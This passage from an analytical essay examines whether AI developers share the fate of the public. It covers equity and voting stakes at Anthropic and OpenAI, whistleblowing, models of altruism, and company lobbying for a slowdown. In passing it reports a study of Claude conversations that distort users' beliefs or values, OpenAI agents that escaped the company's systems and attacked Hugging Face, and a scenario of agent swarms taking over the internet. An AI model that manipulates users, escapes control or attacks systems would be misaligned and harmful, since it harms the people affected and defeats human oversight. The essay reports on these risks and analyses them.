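Precautionary rules can fail for a similar reason. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, examines the precautionary principle, which is roughly that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. She points out that the result depends on how many decisions one considers together. A single new AI product adds almost no risk and may be very useful, so the principle supports allowing it, but all such products together may be dangerous enough to stop. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess products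 individually or together, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will assess them together, given how they have treated climate change.

### Signs that would come early enough

A warning sign helps developers only if it appears while people can still reverse the process, and some of the obvious ones may come too late. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would already find it hard to restrain them, so the trend matters more than the final level.

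Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence more directly, for instance through AI's share of the economy and its role in lawmaking and in large organisations' decisions. These measures could show a change before state budgets did. But a company can give AI a large role in its decisions while people remain able to overrule it, so the measures also need some evidence about who makes the final decisions.

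Changes in how individuals use AI might appear earlier still. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' view of reality, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or get them to act against their values. Following the AI's advice did not count by itself. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 showed a severe risk, though the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Users also rated the riskier conversations more highly, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse.

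In the study, competition links these conversations to the larger process. If teams of people and AI express values that the people alone would not have chosen, but still outperform teams without AI, important work could drift away from what people want. A low rate among individual users doesn't rule this out, because it is weak evidence about AI use in ministries and on company boards.

Accidents may give no warning. Vredenburgh notes that banks ran down their reserves for decades before the 2008 financial crisis. Until the reserves fell low enough, a bank in trouble could borrow from another, and nobody tightened the rules. Central banks now use stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. She wants researchers to develop similar ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

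An AI company could stress-test itself, for example by turning off its AI systems for a week and seeing whether staff could keep the company secure, explain the main research decisions of the past month, and reverse one of them. OpenAI's pauses tested only part of this, because some of its work continued.

The company would need to set the pass mark before the first test, because each year's result might be only slightly worse than the last. An outside regulator would be better placed to set it, since the company saves money on every task it hands to AI.

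## Founders, investors and staff do not share the same stakes

When an AI company saves money by handing work to AI, a founder's shares can rise in value while a contractor who helped build the systems loses their job. The shared-fate argument may therefore hold for only one of them.

### What founders and investors own

The best figures come from Anthropic, which began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share and closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the industry's safety problems, and suggested 2027, according to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline.

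Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million and kept roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They sold only 1.4% of their holdings, but $280 million would keep a family rich even if Anthropic failed. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That would still leave each of them about $4 billion.

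A chief executive can gain a lot without owning shares. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none when the company restructured in 2025. OpenAI's success mainly brings him influence, which is harder to measure or tax than shares.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $1.5 trillion at the listing, so an early investor's stake bought then could have grown up to 24-fold, or somewhat less after dilution from new shares. Alphabet owns nearly 10% of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). These stakes were worth about $149 billion and $159 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has also committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes. Both investors therefore earn money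 from Anthropic's computing spending even if its shares do poorly.

Diversified shareholders have more reason to care about damage to the rest of the economy. Suppose a pension saver has $100,000 in a fund that owns a little of every large company, and AI companies make up 5% of it. If a wave of cyberattacks raises AI shares by 20% and lowers all the others by 2%, the saver gains $1,000 on the AI shares and loses $1,900 on the rest. Mass unemployment might not hurt the fund in this way, because firms that replace their workers with AI can become more profitable too.

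### What staff own

Some employees have also become very rich. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has about 9.5 million shares, nearly all as options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). They would be worth about $790 million at the offer price, minus what he has to pay for them. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) predicts that the listing will create thousands of millionaires on paper among current and former employees. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September.

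Employees earn their shares gradually, a process called vesting. According to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, nothing vests at Anthropic in the first six months (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). OpenAI dropped a similar rule in December 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, so a new employee there can leave earlier and keep some shares.

Shares protect their owner much better once they have been sold for cash. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Anthropic has since arranged more sales, bringing the total to billions of dollars. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) says that OpenAI's programmes have been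 larger. OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 alone.

Since the listing, Anthropic's employees have been able to sell their shares more freely than its founders. They could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must fix the price and date of each sale in advance, often by at least 60 days. The founders can't sell again until the spring of 2027, and must keep most of their shares until that autumn, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Even so, a founder has already taken out far more money than a long-serving employee.

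Contractors usually get no shares. TIME reported in January 2023 that the outsourcing firm Sama paid Kenyan workers take-home wages of between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text for OpenAI. People on such pay can't save much for an emergency.

### What each group would lose

Extinction would kill founders, investors and staff alike, and damage to public information would affect most of them slowly. The table gives rough judgements for the catastrophes in which their losses differ most.

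| Group | Pandemic or blackout | Mass unemployment | Seizure of power | Slow loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and chief executives | Moderate, because they can isolate or leave | Likely gain | Could win or lose almost everything | Late |
| Early investors | Moderate, for the same reason | Likely gain | Depends on whether the ruler respects property | Late |
| Diversified shareholders | Moderate to high, depending on wealth | Shares may rise, but many also need a job | Lose their rights | Lose influence early but keep some income |
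| Senior researchers with equity | Moderate, since many can work from home | Depends on whether shares make up for lost pay | Lose their rights, unless they help the winner | Lose influence when AI does the research |
| Staff and contractors without equity | High if they must work on site | Lose their income | Lose their rights | Early |

If AI causes mass unemployment, whether a person gains or loses depends on how their shares compare with their pay. Suppose AI replaces a company's researchers and contractors, who find no other work for 20 years, and the savings double the company's share price. A founder with $20 billion in shares gains another $20 billion. A senior researcher with $10 million in shares and a salary of $500,000 a year gains $10 million in shares but loses the same amount in pay. A new researcher on the same salary with $1 million in shares ends up $9 million worse off.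 A contractor who earned $50,000 a year and has no shares loses $1 million.

This may already be happening to some contractors. In September 2025 Wired reported that GlobalLogic, which supplied Google with people to rate its AI's answers, had dismissed more than 200 of them. Internal documents suggested that the company was using the raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically. But the dismissals came during a dispute over pay and working conditions, so automation may not have been the reason.

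Researchers who expect AI to take over even their own work have a reason to keep their shares, which pay more if the company needs fewer people. Owning them also gives the researchers a reason to want the automation to succeed.

### Who decides how much risk to run

Anthropic's founders have much more control than their ordinary shares alone would give them. Through a joint company, they own a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so public shareholders can't outvote them. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Alphabet and Amazon together own about a fifth of the company, but their shares carry no general voting rights. Their influence comes from supplying computing power and money.

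Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust offsets some of this control because it elects four of the seven directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. A trustee would die in an extinction like anyone else but would not get rich if the company succeeded. In the formula, a trustee has a normal *L* and a small *B*, and so should accept less risk than a founder would.

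The trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive or run the company, though. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. At the offer price, Narasimhan's shares were worth about $15 million and Liddell's about $0.8 million. Both have much less to gain than a founder, but they still benefit when the share price rises.

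Employees have a separate class of share that lets them vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz says an employee's votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. A recent hire with little to pledge gets little say, and contractors get none.

Staff can also threaten to leave, as nearly all of OpenAI's did when its board dismissed Altman in 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* notes that they held valuable equity. They were waiting to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale would have ended if OpenAI had collapsed. Many may simply have trusted Altman more than a board that explained little. But staff with shares can lose a lot of money when a board acts against the person running the company, even if the board has good reasons.

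In a disaster that people survive, those who choose the risk may be the best protected from it. If a founder with the sheltered developer's *L* of 5 makes the decision about the risky step in the worked example, the company takes it, even if every contractor has an *L* of 200. A founder whose fortune fell from $20 billion to $280 million would lose far more money than a contractor who lost $50,000 a year, but the loss wouldn't put the founder's family in danger, while the contractor might lose their home.

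### What it costs staff to speak out

Staff who can't change a decision from inside can warn the public, but until 2024 OpenAI employees who did so could lose shares they had already earned. In May of that year Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or risk losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he believed the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

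After Piper's report, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the rule and released former staff from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. But people who had signed out of fear had stayed silent, so the threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out.

In June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to allow open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too weak because they mostly cover illegal acts,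 and many of the dangers of AI don't involve breaking the law.

Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees of frontier companies who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job includes assessing or managing such risks. It might not protect someone who trains models.

Coxon, who trained models, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He resigned on 8 September 2026, after four months, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His first Anthropic shares would have vested two months later, but he kept his equity in OpenAI. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years before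 leaving, so they had presumably kept shares in the company they left.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that competition would force companies to cut corners. In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, he explained why his colleagues keep building something they fear. He wrote that many at OpenAI have not taken the danger to heart, while people at Anthropic understand it but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. If he is right, premise 2 of the shared-fate argument is weak at OpenAI, and premise 3 fails at Anthropic because staff see little added risk in racing. This is one man's impression, although he had spent three years at the two companies.

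Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. By staying, he keeps some influence over how Anthropic trains its models and can keep earning shares.

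### Are the warnings marketing?

Several technology executives and investors dismissed the warnings. George Arison, the head of the dating app Grindr, told the BBC that Anthropic's staff might believe what they said, or might be trying to attract investors by making AI sound powerful enough to justify the company's valuation. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told an investor conference that Coxon's claims were untrue, and the investor Brad Gerstner called them "ridiculous hyperbole". Other critics suspected that Anthropic wanted regulation strict enough to keep out new competitors.

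There is evidence against the marketing theory, although the timing fits it because Anthropic was about to list its shares. Coxon had just given up his claim to those shares, and he also accused OpenAI, where he still had equity. Gerstner, an early investor in Anthropic, should have welcomed the warnings if he thought they would raise the share price. Arison told some of his engineers to stop using Anthropic's products because of the warnings, which lost the company some business. And according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing for investors mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down.

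Coxon answered that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words in public and admit to more fear in private. That claim is hard to check. He may also have gained from resigning, since his post had more than 115 million views, and that much attention can lead to a book or a new job. But he could not have known the post would spread so far, and he was certain to lose the equity.

Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, questioned Coxon's expertise, comparing asking him about extinction to asking an air-conditioning repairman about climate change. This is a fair reason not to rely on Coxon alone, because training models doesn't make someone an expert on how they will affect society. It is less convincing against Hubinger, who studies how to make models safe. The sceptics have interests as well. Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, had just agreed to buy Hugging Face.

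### How safety researchers save

People's savings might show whether they believe their own warnings about AI. In November 2026, Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety how they plan for retirement. The Greek site Imera Zante summarises the interviews.

| Person | Estimated danger from AI | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century | Pays the maximum into his pension, avoids direct investment in frontier AI companies |
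| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction in the coming decades | Saves more than before, much of it in AI infrastructure |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, perhaps within five years | Doesn't plan for retirement |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Plans much as he otherwise would, with some bets on AI |
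| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50% chance of extinction within a decade | Has added nothing to his pension for about ten years |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Disaster on the scale of COVID-19 quite likely within five years | Invests cautiously and has not changed his plans |

Four of the six still save, but this doesn't show that they are insincere. Money is useless to someone who is dead, so a saver should plan mainly for the futures in which they survive. At a return of 5% a year, $1 grows to about $2.65 in 20 years. A 50% chance of extinction before then cuts the expected amount to about $1.33, which is still more than the original dollar. Yampolskiy similarly says that he would rather not be poor if humanity survives. A 0.1% chance of survival would hardly justify saving for the returns, but his 99.9% estimate of extinction covers a whole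 century, so he may think he has a better chance of reaching retirement.

Krueger has made larger sacrifices. He says he turned down very large sums from technology companies and decided not to have children. His choices are better evidence of sincerity than a pension account. But six people chosen by a news outlet can't represent the field, and none of them now works for a frontier AI company.

Gleave saves more because he fears that AI will eliminate many jobs and make his future income uncertain. About half of his portfolio is in global index funds, and he also owns shares in data-centre companies and makers of memory chips. If AI matters less than he expects, he will lose money on these shares but still have years of pay to recover it. If AI replaces him, the shares should rise when his pay stops. Anthropic's employees get similar insurance as part of their pay, while a contractor who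 rates a chatbot's answers would have to buy it out of their wages.

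## Whether concern for others can do the work of shared fate

Other-regarding motives are reasons to prevent harm that don't depend on suffering it oneself. For example, a founder who loses nothing when a contractor's income disappears may still care about the contractor. If a catastrophe would spare or enrich developers, this concern, rather than fear for themselves, would have to motivate them to prevent it.

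### Altruism, duty, loyalty and reputation

An altruistic developer wants other people to do well and judges a decision by how much difference it makes to them. A developer with a sense of duty thinks that certain acts, such as gambling with strangers' lives, are wrong even when refusing changes nothing. If a rival is certain to release a dangerous model next week, the altruist may see little harm in releasing an equally dangerous one today, but the dutiful developer still refuses.

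Loyalty is concern for particular people, such as colleagues or compatriots. It can work against safety, as when an engineer hides a failed test to protect the team.

Care for reputation is a borderline case of concern for others, because a chief executive who wants to stay respected is thinking mainly of himself. But he can lose respect over a disaster that does him no other harm, so this motive can restrain a developer when shared fate doesn't. It works only if other people can trace the harm to the company.

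### How much concern would be enough

Altruism is the easiest of these motives to add to the earlier formula. Let *a* be the weight a developer puts on other people's losses, so that *a* = 0 means complete selfishness and *a* = 1 means that a stranger's loss counts as much as the developer's own. Everyone together loses *H*, which includes the developer's *L*, so others lose *H* − *L*. The risky step is then worth taking when

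(1 − *p*)*B* > *p*(*L* − *E* + *a*(*H* − *L*)).

For the sheltered developer, suppose *p* = 0.01, *B* = 1, *L* = 5, *E* = 0 and *H* = 10,000. The expected gain is 0.99 and the expected loss is 0.05 + 99.95*a*, so the developer refrains once *a* exceeds 0.0094, or about 0.01. A developer willing to give up 1 to save strangers from losing 100 would therefore refrain.

The threshold depends on what the developer counts and believes.

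| Developer | Smallest *a* that stops the step |
|---|---|
| Sheltered, counts the full harm to others | 0.009 |
| The same, but also counts others' gains if all goes well (*S* = 20) | 0.012 |
| Enriched by the catastrophe (*E* = 20) | 0.011 |
| Sheltered, but believes *p* is 0.1% | 0.10 |
| Sheltered, but feels no harm above 100 as any worse than 100 | 0.94 |

Getting rich from the catastrophe barely raises the threshold, because a gain of 20 is tiny compared with a harm of 10,000. So modest concern for others could stop a developer who would get rich, even though self-interest would not. The last two rows are more worrying, because a developer who underestimates the danger needs about ten times as much concern, and one who can't feel the size of the harm has to care about strangers almost as much as about themselves.

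When developers compete, concern for others makes each increase in risk smaller but doesn't stop risk from rising. In the earlier race, a developer with an *L* of 200 accepted an extra 0.4 percentage points of risk to beat a rival. With *a* = 0.01, its loss in a catastrophe rises to 298, so it refuses that increase. But it would still accept an extra 0.2 points if that were enough to win, and the rival could then do the same.

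Concern for others can even speed up the race. If a developer believes that its own system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 2% chance, it will expect launching first to lower the risk by one percentage point. The more it cares about other people, the more it will want to win. If both companies believe they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong, but both will hurry for the public's sake.

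### Why people act on less concern than they have

People often show far more concern than the formula requires when the choice is simple. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let participants choose between getting $6 while a stranger got $1 and getting $5 each. About 74% chose the equal split. Giving up $1 to give someone else $4 more implies an *a* of at least 0.25.

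In a second version, participants still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but didn't know whether the $6 option would hurt or help the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44% didn't click. Among those whose options were in fact the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the equal split.

The groups were small, with 19 people in the first version and 32 in the second, but later studies have also found that people avoid information. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 22 of these studies and found that about 40% of people avoided free information about how their choice would affect others. Altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information.

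A company could do the same by not running a test or not searching its logs. Its managers might be sincere in saying they would never release a model they knew to be dangerous. A developer with a conscience therefore has a reason not to want the better information Barnett proposes as a remedy, and he didn't discuss this obstacle.

Concern also grows slowly, or not at all, with the number of victims. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to stop birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Respondents read that even the largest number was only about 2% of the population, so some may reasonably have seen little difference. In a 2005 study by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, people gave more to one identified sick child than to a group of eight who needed the same total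 sum. However, a large 2023 replication of a related American study found no preference for an identified victim.

If developers are like the people in the bird survey, the last row of the table describes them best. They might work hard to prevent a death they can picture and do little more to prevent a million deaths. This may be less of a problem for a company than for an individual donor, because a company can write down the numbers and require its staff to use them.

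Markets may further weaken concern for others. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) gave people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a laboratory mouse. When people decided alone, 46% let the mouse die for the money. In a second group, a seller entrusted with a mouse bargained with a buyer over €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In this group, 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. With several buyers and sellers, the figure was 76%. A seller in that larger market could reason that a buyer they refused would go to someone else. AI companies similarly argue that if they held back, their rivals would go ahead.

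Later work makes the effect look smaller. Participants in the markets traded over several rounds, while those deciding alone chose once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023) found that people who decide alone also become less moral when they face the choice repeatedly, and attributed the decline to repetition. Huber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design a test of whether competition harms moral behaviour. Across more than 18,000 participants, competition harmed moral behaviour slightly on average, but results varied considerably between designs.

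*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) is probably the experiment closest to an AI company's position. Firms could sell a cheap product that harmed an outsider or a more expensive one that didn't. Many Swiss buyers and sellers kept choosing the harmless product, even when the researchers increased competition. Chinese participants chose the harmful product more often, though they showed as much concern for others as the Swiss did outside the market. So concern for others can still influence what people do in a market, but we can't infer how a company will behave from how kind its managers are outside work. None of these experiments involved billions of dollars or a risk of catastrophe.

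### Missions, pledges and a dropped promise

AI companies have written concern for others into their founding documents. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would decide whether a project qualified.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business has been since October 2025. Delaware law requires directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a member of the public who thinks the company is endangering them can't. The legal form protects directors who want to give up profit for safety but doesn't require anyone to do so. A company can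 also give up its public benefit status, as Musk's xAI did in 2024.

The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their equity is more personal. If a founder treats the donated money as lost, the *B* in the worked example falls from 1 to 0.2. The sheltered developer would still take the step, because the expected gain of 0.198 exceeds the expected loss of 0.05. But the concern for others needed to stop it falls from 0.0094 to about 0.0015.

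Founders who value the donations as much as money for themselves get no such benefit, because *B* stays at 1. They might feel obliged to earn more for their charities. The pledge is only weak evidence that they will take less risk, though it is good evidence that they care about others.

Anthropic's most relevant promise, made in 2023, was to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the promise less than three years later, in a rewrite of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

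The company may have made this change out of greed, since a pause costs money, but an altruist might have made it too, reasoning that stopping alone would give the lead to someone worse. The change is harder to reconcile with a sense of duty. The promise was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it looked futile, and the company withdrew it for that case.

Amodei still makes a similar promise in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why Amodei would notice if this happened, or why he would then stop.

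Concern for others also depends on what people think is good for others. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes earlier Axios reporting that some Anthropic employees have come to expect that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Amodei disputed that reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. An altruist who thought the handover would go well would have no reason to prevent a slow loss of human control, even if most people wanted it prevented.

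### Asking governments for a slower pace

In May 2025 Barnett proposed a test of whether competition forces AI companies to move faster than they want. If it did, he would expect them to lobby for rules that slow everyone, and to move as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no such lobbying, and took this as a sign that they didn't want a much slower pace.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support international work on the technical methods and rules that a deliberate, industry-wide slowdown would need. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that the statement did not call for a change of pace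 now.

Alongside junior staff, the signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

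This was some of the evidence Barnett was looking for, since the signatories described the trap he doubted. But preparing a brake requires much less sacrifice than using it, and a company could sign without giving up a day of work.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly the summer and could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also thought that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

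He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law might otherwise forbid it.
3. Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

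The second step raises a legal problem because competitors who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to a Chinese-language report, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. This legal risk gives even a sincere company a reason to lobby instead of calling its rivals.

Amodei thinks calls to pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This supports both Barnett's argument and Shulman's. Amodei says new evidence changed his mind, which fits Barnett's view that companies mainly lack knowledge. But once he wanted to go slower, he found that he needed his rivals to slow down too, as Shulman would expect.

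### What Anthropic asked Congress for

The first bill to become public was much weaker than the essay. Anthropic had been showing it to congressional offices before Politico published it on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

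Hashim (2026) compares Anthropic's AI bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Both bills would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves. Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. Anthropic's bill would also override several states' frontier AI laws and would never let the department set standards for what counts as safe. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

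Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Bullock's suggestion that someone who cared about safety might still limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had grounds for distrust after its dispute with the Pentagon, and in June the government had also made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

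Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino says some ideas, including those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were too new to have become legal text. He also promised to revise the section on state laws. His explanation is plausible, since the essay was only a month old. But a company's draft usually contains what it most wants or thinks it can get, and Anthropic's didn't include a slower pace.

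Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Over the previous year it had also spent at least $90,000 in California to support building data centres, which would help AI develop faster.

On 30 November Amodei proposed much stricter rules. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a law under which regulators could block a company from training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Except for safety work, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm they caused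 through carelessness.

Anthropic said it would begin with a 14-day wait of its own, alongside the six-week training delay. Lotz reports that the wait will apply after each model that "advances the frontier". Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay a few hours later. They want a limit on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and the limit would rise as companies showed they could control stronger systems. According to UA.News, they did not specify what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Their essay is therefore weaker evidence of support for binding rules than Amodei's is.

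By early December, Barnett's test had a different result from the one he saw in 2025. One leading company was publicly asking for a law that would slow it down, and another had accepted the principle. Anthropic had also begun to slow down alone, which was more than the test required. But the only bill known to have come from either company would hardly have slowed anyone, and no draft containing Amodei's new rules had become public. States were still doing most of the regulating. There is fairly good evidence that some leaders now want a slower collective pace, but it is much less clear how hard their companies will lobby for it.

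### Fear, concern or commercial interest

The test can't show why a company wants to slow down. A selfish developer who fears death would ask for a slower pace, and so would an altruist or a market leader who wants to keep its lead.

Fear for oneself fits the timing best at OpenAI. Altman said the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the agents had escaped from his own company's systems. But the damage so far had fallen mostly on others, and he said he wanted time for society to prepare. Amodei's two reasons in September also concern dangers to the public, though they are compatible with self-interest because a loss of control over AI would affect him too.

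Harms that spare or enrich developers would better test whether developers are motivated by fear for themselves or concern for others. Amodei's September essay lists serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, but his five principles for a law concentrate on biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security, and most of these dangers could reach developers. The draft bill also leaves out AI-powered fraud, as Mother Jones points out. Self-interest would predict these choices, but anyone worried mainly about mass deaths would choose much the same list, and a law on frontier safety is not the natural place for unemployment policy.

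There is a good commercial case for slowing down together. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each new model costs far more than the last, so investors can see a clearer path to profit if the spending race ends, UA.News reports. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". On 30 November Anthropic's shares rose 16%, to $106.45. The rise suggests that investors weren't afraid of the delay, but it doesn't show that they liked it, because a broker had also recommended the shares that day and the company had joined a major share index.

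Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, where a market leader helps write rules that keep competitors out. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, made this charge in 2025. Amodei's proposal would exempt small companies and cover only frontier ones, which counts against the charge, but he would let an agency decide which companies count as frontier. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge, because capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, and businesses lose influence over an issue when the public starts to care about it. The leaked bill did circulate privately, and the people who wrote it promised changes within days of it becoming public.

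Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* found in late 2024 that Musk was the only current head of a giant technology company who explicitly called AI an existential risk. The others mostly dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. This suggests that warnings about extinction are not simply good for business, since the largest companies would then be expected to make them most often. Fear of AI can still help a particular company that sells itself as the safe choice.

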